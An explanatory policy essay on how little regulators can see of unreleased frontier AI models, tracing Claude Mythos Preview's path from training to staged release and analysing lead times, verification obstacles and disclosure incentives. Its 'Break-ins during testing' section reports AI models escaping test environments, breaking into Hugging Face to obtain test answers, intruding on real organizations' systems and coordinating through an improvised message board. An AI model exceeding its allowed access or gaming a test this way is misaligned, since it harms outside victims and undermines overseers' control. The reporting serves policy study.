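# What regulators know about unreleased frontier AI, and rules that adapt to fast-changing technology

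## The stages of a frontier AI model and what a regulator can see at each

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the money and chips to train one, and most proposals for AI regulation target these frontier developers. A developer typically has a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it, and some models never go on general sale. A government that wants to regulate frontier models therefore cannot see the newest ones, and by the time it has written a rule for those it can see, developers have usually built newer models.

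*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, divided a model's life into development, deployment and post-deployment, and argued that rules had to reach all three. Five stages are more useful for working out what an outsider can see: training, testing, internal deployment (use only within the company that built the model), release to selected partners, and public release. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has been overtaken by newer models, but it is a good example because the company's own documents and an accidental leak make its early history unusually easy to date.

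### One model, from training towards release

Training has two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, explains that the company saved "snapshots" of the model at various points during training and also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. At this stage, the model therefore exists in several related versions, and a regulator who asks about it has to specify which one. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview's general capabilities would be very strong.

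Outsiders can see only the buildings. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers using satellite images, local permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* explains how it counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside and then the probable number of chips. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its database covered only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026 (with a range of 30% to 79%), and who uses a given site, and how much of it, is often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, and found company announcements that did not match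 the activity on the ground. Satellite images are good for catching such mismatches, but they cannot show the chips or what the chips are computing. An outsider can conclude that a company is able to train a very large model, but not whether it is doing so, has finished, or is using the same machines to serve existing customers.

Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model and on the helpful-only version. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organizations, to examine for risks such as cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. A government may know a good deal about a model at this stage, but only because the developer gave it access before release. Without that access, an outsider could find no trace of the testing.

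Next comes internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before deploying a model internally, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026.

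The public found out by accident thirty days later. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described a finished model that was more powerful than any the company had built and posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was already testing the model with "early access customers". If the store had been configured correctly, outsiders would have had to wait for the company to disclose the model.

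On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and mentioned more than 40 others with access. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. The system card, which runs to more than 240 pages, came out the same day, six weeks after internal use began. In June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model was thus released in stages, from staff to a few customers to some 200 organizations, and at each stage outsiders learned what those with access chose to publish.

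Mythos Preview stopped at that stage, and Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Public release came with a successor, which Anthropic (2026) issued in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Once a model is generally available, anyone can query it, and outsiders start to produce evidence that the developer does not control and that internal use does not generate. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as examples.

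Even after public release, a regulator can see only the version on sale. Developers often keep helpful-only versions for their own research, as Kwon and Casper point out, and may give an internal system permissions that customers' chatbots lack, such as running code on company servers or launching new training runs. Kwon and Casper also doubt that internal deployment always has a starting date. A company can gradually come to rely on an experimental model every day while engineers keep retraining it and connecting it to other tools. Mythos Preview has a known internal deployment date, February 24, because Anthropic held a review, opened access on that day, and later made the date public.

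### Existence, capability, internal use, release

A regulator may want to know that a model exists, what it can do, how the company uses it, and whether and when the company will release it. With Mythos Preview, these facts became known at different times.

The leak revealed the model's existence and the company's own description of its capabilities. Detailed test results followed on April 7. How a company uses a model internally is harder to learn, and can't be inferred from the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can show what models can do, but not how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. If two developers had equally capable models, and one used its model to tidy up documentation while the other used its model to design the next one, testing the models would not reveal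 the difference in use.

Release is different again because it is a company's decision rather than a property of the model. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview because of what its testing showed about the model's hacking skills. If a regulator had asked on February 24 when the public would get the model, the company may well not have known. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of the most capable systems will never be released and will be used only inside the companies that made them.

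A regulator who is told the answer to any of these questions may still be unable to check it. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic concluded, among other things, that the risk from the model automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, the company based its judgment primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The judgment may have been right. Readers of the report can learn what Anthropic believes and roughly why, but to verify the judgment they would need access to the model, or at least to the 16 staff members.

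Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims from Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The system's maintainers have since patched the flaw, and outsiders can inspect it. For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details. When the company later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that the company had those details in April. These checks can establish that the model found certain flaws, but not that it lacks some other dangerous ability, which is usually the claim a regulator most needs to check.

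A developer can also tell a regulator in confidence what it never tells the public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but require public reports on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. The government's own procedures can be secret too. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, since attackers could exploit a list of unpatched flaws, but it means the public has to trust the regulator's reading as well as the developer's. Confidential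 information may also be no better checked than public statements. Kwon and Casper note that neither state law has a mechanism for verifying the summaries.

### Why legal duties start at sale or release

Under most product law, a firm's duties begin when its product goes on sale. This is a sensible default because a sale has a date and leaves records. It is also when people outside the firm begin to bear the risk. A rule that applied much earlier would require firms to file paperwork on every prototype they discard.

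Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws inherited this design along with its assumptions: that development comes first and deployment afterwards, that the risks come from outside use, and that duties should therefore begin at market entry. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and treat internal use through separate provisions. The EU's AI Act speaks of "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The latter includes supply for a company's "own use", so the Act may well reach internal systems, but the boundaries remain untested, and the detailed reports on a model's capabilities fall due only when it goes on the market. (Medicines regulators, by contrast, see trial plans and results while a drug is still in testing.)

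The assumptions hold well for a kettle, which doesn't endanger the public while it is in the factory's test room or help design the next kettle. They fit Mythos Preview poorly. Anthropic held its 24-hour review because it thought the model could do damage before any customer used it, and the system card describes problematic actions by early internal versions. Developers also use their models to build later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper quote him in arguing that internal deployment is upstream of everything the public eventually gets. If they are right, a rule triggered by release takes effect after some of the most important decisions have been made.

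### Not seeing and not keeping up

Moving the trigger earlier would help a regulator see more, but technology would still tend to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976. Its drafters tried to write in technology-neutral terms but did not foresee the disputes over home video recorders and, later, streaming. Lawmakers in this position can regulate without enough facts or do nothing, and neither option is attractive.

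The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). No one can study many of the effects earlier because they do not exist until people have deployed the technology widely and built other things around it, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Unlike the pacing problem, which concerns the speed of institutions, Collingridge's dilemma would trouble even a fast legislature, because acting quickly does not supply the missing knowledge. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the two as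 separate difficulties, with the pacing problem making the dilemma worse.

While a model is in internal use, it is about as easy to control as it will ever be, because one company runs it and can switch it off. This is also when outsiders know least about it. Collingridge's account does not require that anyone already have the missing knowledge, but the developer of an unreleased model has some of it. Disclosure can in principle correct that information asymmetry, but a reporting law cannot make a company disclose what it has not noticed. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and Anthropic admits that it discovered, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting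 on thin evidence and waiting while risks grow, and traces it both to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers keep to themselves.

Regulators lack information about unreleased models, and the law changes slowly. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. If an official had worked in Anthropic's offices from February 24 with access to everything, the official would have known about the model six weeks before its announcement, but would have had only the powers that existing law provided. Six weeks is too short for a legislature to agree on what to do about software that finds serious flaws in every major operating system. Even a legislature that could rewrite its rules overnight would not have known on February 25 that it had a reason to do so.

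The problems are partly connected, however. Collingridge wanted societies to deal with the dilemma by favoring choices they could correct later, rather than by forecasting better. They would keep several options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and avoid depending on a few huge installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. Much of the case for adaptive regulation resembles it. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, and when a model is used only inside the company that built it, the people best placed to notice all work for that company.

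## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

The length of a developer's head start depends on which event counts as its end. With Mythos Preview, the leak came 30 days after internal use began in February 2026, and the detailed test results came after six weeks. Ordinary customers waited longer, but had access to the model's successor, Claude Fable 5, by June 12. That day the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying it to foreigners, and the company briefly withdrew it from everybody. If Fable 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at ordinary work, which seems likely, the public was up to three and a half months behind Anthropic's own staff. The delay may have been longer for hacking, because Fable is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute,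 a think tank close to the Trump administration.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and research by the day it was announced, sometimes without much human involvement. The company rated the model highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

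A reportedly leaked copy of the Commerce Department's order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. The America First Policy Institute notes that some reports suggest Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June, around the time the government was lifting its restrictions.

### Longer waits at OpenAI, and a company with no releases

OpenAI has had longer gaps, though people count them from different points. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that the company finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Staff did not have the finished model for all of that time, because it still needed post-training. Buck also counts ten months of secrecy for o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). He counts from November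 2023, by which time a precursor known as Q\* existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The precursor was presumably much weaker than the released model.

OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. During those months, a regulator would have known that o3 existed but could not have tried it without OpenAI's help.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, so GPT-5 did not show the limit of the company's abilities in mathematics. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported in late August that the public would not get the withheld model for months.

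Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute complains that the US government has no visibility into the company. It could be months ahead of the public frontier or well behind it, and outsiders have no product to test.

These cases are probably not typical, because they include only models whose dates eventually came out through a developer, a leak or a rumor. A model that a company used for a while and then quietly replaced would not appear among them.

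### Two estimates of the lead

The America First Policy Institute says unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. That is consistent with Mythos Preview, which was six weeks to three and a half months ahead, depending on what one counts. But the institute does not explain where the figure comes from, so it would be a poor basis for a legal deadline.

Buck instead estimated how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to a safety researcher as the private information that comes with a job at a frontier developer. The crystal ball would show what the researcher would otherwise learn later. Buck's median guess is two and a half months, similar to the median view among the company staff Buck asked. This estimate covers much more than capability, including how companies train their models to behave and how their people react to bad news. On capability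 alone, Buck doubts that insiders now learn much sooner than everyone else.

Buck is also an unusually well-informed outsider, because he talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears the rumors. An official without such contacts would presumably be further behind.

The two numbers are close, but that is weak evidence because neither comes from testing an unreleased model. A proper measurement would resemble Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's capability index. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch can calculate this because models on both sides are public and have scores and release dates, but the equivalent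 data for unreleased models is missing.

### Why developers wait

Much of the delay before release comes from ordinary work. According to the America First Policy Institute, staff spend weeks fine-tuning a new model to refuse harmful requests, building infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improving it on the tasks that matter most. How long this takes depends on the model. One that is very expensive to run may work well for a few hundred researchers but be impractical as a product for millions of people.

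Developers can also withhold some of a model's abilities because of safety concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would initially limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public and the testers would then use a model with the same name but different abilities, and the number of months between release dates would not reflect that gap.

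Companies also have a reason to keep models that speed up AI research to themselves, because selling access would help competitors with their own research. AI Frontiers gives the example of a Google coding assistant, trained on the company's proprietary data, that only Google's engineers can use. This incentive grows as models become more useful for research. According to company figures that the America First Policy Institute cites, Anthropic's output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of that code.

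Competition also pushes companies to release models sooner, because a company that holds one back earns nothing from customers for it and may be overtaken. Buck thinks OpenAI probably can't wait seven months again, and expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term. It could then grow sharply if one company pulled far ahead and had less reason to hurry. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap in capabilities is probably already widening, because developers now give selected partners access before the public.

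Buck and the institute disagree less than they seem to, because Buck is mostly concerned with what outsiders know and the institute with what they can use. Most outsiders could read Mythos Preview's test results but never got to use the model. Regulators need to know about a model more urgently than they need to use it, but they may have to use it to check the developer's account.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

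Discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026 show what can happen while unreleased models are ahead of public ones, and who hears about it. On November 30, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government.

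Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems already in use. It did not name the companies or the systems, and it was unclear at the time whether the agency meant Monday's research. The NSA and two other agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The same day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, declared their support for a faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

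Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On December 3, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Monday's research. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). People online were speculating that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, both widely used on the internet, had been broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

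Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses on December 5, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the official US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop such attacks. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

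The companies also defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. But they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the flaws only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected systems completely.

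Staff at two companies knew about the discovery first, then US officials, then the cyber agency of Britain, a close US ally. Everyone else found out last and got only an outline. At each step, someone chose to pass the information on. The companies mentioned no law requiring them to report it, and the British agency relied on what its American partner shared. A government without such a partner may have learned of the discovery from the news.

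Because the dates are missing, outsiders can't check whether "promptly" is accurate or work out how long the companies had models this useful for codebreaking before officials heard about them. The companies also didn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether any of them has since gone on sale.

Keeping the methods secret skews the public record, though it's easy to defend because publishing them would help attackers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic also published November's theoretical attack, but withheld the findings that concern cryptography now in use. Anyone who judges these models by the published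 results will therefore tend to underestimate them.

### Break-ins during testing

An unreleased model can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. They reached the production database that held the solutions, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

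At least one of the models was therefore unreleased. The wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and it's hard to say whether Sol could have managed the break-in alone. Still, this case shows that harm can come before release. It also shows that a victim may not know which model was involved, since Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not identify it.

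OpenAI staff had received an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. They traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the incident, but limited the request to the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), which left out the June warning.

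OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts. Anthropic later counted four incidents. In all four, Claude was running in a test meant to be a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three only by searching past records, so a duty to report such incidents immediately would have achieved little.

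These incidents are weaker evidence about unreleased models. Claude was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, but testers remove safeguards from both released and unreleased models, so the missing safeguards don't show that the models involved were unreleased.

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, reported a further incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Selected partners had received Mythos 5 by mid-June, so its existence was not secret when UK AISI reported the incident.

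## Why outsiders cannot verify what developers have or will release

Much of what outsiders have learned about unreleased models came from leaks, accidents or the companies themselves. Regulators can't rely on leaks and accidents, and a company's account is useful only to the extent that someone can check it. Several separate obstacles make checking hard, and a law that removes one may leave the others in place.

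### Internal use leaves few traces

Public release of a model brings customer complaints, independent tests and press coverage, so somebody will probably notice if the developer makes a false claim about it. The developer also has a reason to fix problems that everybody can see. Kwon and Casper emphasize that internal use produces neither this information nor this pressure to fix problems.

Accident reports fill part of this gap. But a regulator who hears about a model only when something goes wrong doesn't know how it normally operates, which makes a worrying change hard to spot. Suppose a developer reports that an internal model deleted some files without permission. An official would want to know whether this was the first time in a million tasks or the fifth time that week. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators are better placed because they keep inspectors at the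 plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outside researchers can at least try to repeat a test if the model is on sale, but for an internal model they have only the company's description.

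A regulator could still make an educated guess. If unreleased models are typically about two months ahead, then the best public model plus two months' progress is a reasonable estimate of what a leading developer has internally. But this is a guess about the average developer, and it would be least accurate if one company had made a sudden jump, which is when a regulator would most want to know. Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think outsiders can't confidently extrapolate either the uses or the risks of internal systems. They are surely right about the uses, because no trend line can show whether a company has let its model launch training runs.

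### Powers that depend on knowing where to look

Regulators usually first establish that an activity falls within their jurisdiction, then demand information about it, judge whether the firm has complied, and penalize it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that this order doesn't work for internal models. Whether a law covers a model depends on facts such as how much computation went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. The developer has those facts, and officials cannot demand them until they have shown that the law applies.

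The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying non-compliant systems would take effect only when a developer made a system available outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, technically in violation, and nobody would detect it unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

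In practice, officials would have more trouble identifying models than companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are well known to train frontier models, so officials would know where to send a request, but they might not know what to ask for. In early March 2026, an official who had never heard of Mythos Preview could not have asked for its test results by name, but could have asked for a list of every model in internal use, if the law allowed such an open-ended request. Lawmakers can address this problem by requiring developers to report information without being asked. New York's registration requirement does some of this, though it identifies companies rather than their internal models.

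Officials may not know that a company with no products and little publicity has trained anything the law covers, so even making a first request to it is difficult.

### Models that change between reports

Developers have to keep their public models fairly stable because customers build products on them. Internal models don't have this constraint, so engineers can keep changing them, or make several copies of one and develop each for a different purpose. An accurate report to a regulator may therefore describe a model that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

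Lawmakers have tried to deal with this by requiring new assessments or disclosures after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day throughout February. By March the system might be substantially more capable, but the company would not have had to disclose anything if it considered each change immaterial.

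Whether an improvement counts as material can depend on which earlier version the model is compared with. Suppose a developer counts an improvement of 5% or more as material, and its model gets 1% better every working day. If staff compare each version with the previous day's, no change reaches 5%, even though the model is about 82% better after 60 working days. If they compare each version with the one in the last report, the improvement passes 5% on the fifth day.

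Part of this obstacle is a drafting problem that lawmakers could solve by specifying the baseline for measuring changes. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety justification. The natural reading is that changes are measured from the last full assessment, so small changes should add up. But the developer still interprets the rule and chooses the measurements, and there is no single scale of capability on which a 1% change could be measured.

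Kwon and Casper consider mechanical triggers, such as a limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model. These would be harder for companies to game and easier for regulators to verify, but they may track risk poorly. A model that wrote millions of routine reports would exceed such a limit long before one that briefly helped design a weapon.

### What developers don't know either

A developer doesn't have a complete record of what its own model can do, so a regulator couldn't get one just by seeing the developer's files. Developers train a frontier model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one by one. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the developer Google DeepMind, describe the capabilities of frontier systems as often unpredictable.

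Test results depend on effort and method. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed on the tenth, with a better-worded prompt, or with a tool for running code. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that the testers didn't get it to do so with the methods and time they had. If testing doesn't reveal a dangerous ability, a careful developer can therefore honestly report only that its staff didn't find one and how hard they looked.

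Release plans are uncertain because the company can change its mind. Safety findings kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and a government order interrupted the sale of Fable 5 in June 2026. Competition can also change plans. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A company that can redirect its research that quickly can probably move a release date too.

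Even a truthful statement about release can be a poor forecast. In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It kept to that statement, but within ten weeks the public could use a successor. A regulator who inferred from the statement that the public would wait a long time for a model of that general class would have been wrong.

Regulators therefore need to distinguish facts that only the developer knows from facts that nobody knows yet. On February 25, Anthropic's staff knew that Mythos Preview existed and outsiders didn't, but Anthropic could have told a regulator in one email. Nobody knew whether the model had a dangerous ability that tests had not yet revealed, so even a regulator with access to all of Anthropic's files could not have found out. Perhaps nobody knew the release date yet either.

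Disclosure can help only with facts that someone knows but hasn't shared. If nobody knows the answer, someone has to do more testing, or the regulator needs a rule that works without the answer.

### Why silence doesn't give developers away

Economists have a well-known argument that hidden facts should not stay hidden for long. In Grossman's (1981) version, from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards.

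Suppose a box of apples is labeled "at least six". A buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unraveling, because the sellers with the best goods disclose first, then the next best disclose to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and so on. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

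In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a "persuasion game," in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker's best strategy is to assume that whatever the party withholds is bad, and the party's best response is to disclose everything. If this carried over to frontier AI, regulators would hardly need reporting laws, because they could treat a developer's silence about its bioweapons tests as an admission that the results were bad.

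The result mostly doesn't carry over, because it depends on claims being free to check and on outsiders knowing that the firm has the information. Milgrom went further and assumed that the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists several other assumptions, including that quality runs along a single scale and that rival sellers don't react to one another. Most of these assumptions fail for unreleased models.

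Grossman contrasts a count of apples, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Outsiders could check a few of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, such as the flaw in OpenBSD, which its maintainers could inspect. A claim that a model poses very little risk of automating AI research is much closer to the doctor's claim. To check it, officials would need access to the model and the staff. They would also need experts, computers and secure premises, because developers reasonably fear that their trade secrets could reach competitors through a security breach or a public-records request.

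Outsiders also often don't know whether a developer has anything to disclose. A company that says nothing may have no new model, a model it hasn't tested for the danger in question, or a model with alarming test results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) analyzed this kind of situation, in which managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

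The apples make it possible to calculate how many sellers can hide. Suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and half of the sellers haven't looked inside their boxes. Buyers can't tell these ignorant sellers from evasive ones, so they treat all silent sellers alike. Let *t* be the number of apples below which an informed seller stays silent. The ignorant sellers' boxes hold 50 apples on average and the evasive sellers' boxes hold *t*/2, so the average box from a silent seller holds

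(50 + *t*²/200) / (1 + *t*/100)

apples. A seller with exactly *t* apples must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*, which gives a *t* of about 41. Every informed seller with fewer than 41 apples can hide among the ignorant. Even if only one seller in ten is ignorant, those with fewer than about 24 can still hide. A little doubt about who knows what is enough to protect the worst sellers, and those are the ones a regulator most wants to find.

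A developer must also have something to lose by staying silent. Grossman's silent seller gets a lower price, but a model used only internally has no buyers. A regulator might become very suspicious of a quiet developer, but if the company needs nobody's permission to use its model internally, it can stay silent anyway.

Finally, a developer's audiences disagree about what counts as good news. Investors may be pleased that a model is unusually good at hacking, while a regulator may be alarmed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a version of the disclosure problem in which silence can be the safest choice for a firm that is unsure what its audience prefers.

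Developers may also withhold warnings because of what competitors would learn from them. Ding models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also shows rivals that the laboratory is probably ahead, because advanced projects find such evidence more often. Rivals may then speed up their own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this than a less advanced one, so it stays silent more often.

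Suppose, for illustration, that a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory and that the laboratory's private cost of preparing one falls anywhere between 0 and 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Half of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival finds it worthwhile to speed up if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that it faces an advanced one. Ding's formulas imply that advanced laboratories publish a warning 11% of the time and less advanced ones 17%, and that the rival speeds up after 29% of warnings.

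If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning from 2 to 4, all three percentages double. The public hears about more dangers, but each warning is also twice as likely to make the rival hurry. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce that reaction, which supports letting developers report privately to a regulator. These results are theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also included benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning.

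Unraveling is often incomplete in ordinary markets too. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants usually didn't publish their hygiene reports until regulators made them. All cigarette manufacturers have been reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because the news would reduce demand for the whole industry. Developers with relatively safe models might hesitate for the same reason. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can also disclose selectively, highlighting favorable benchmarks and saying less about limitations and safety risks.

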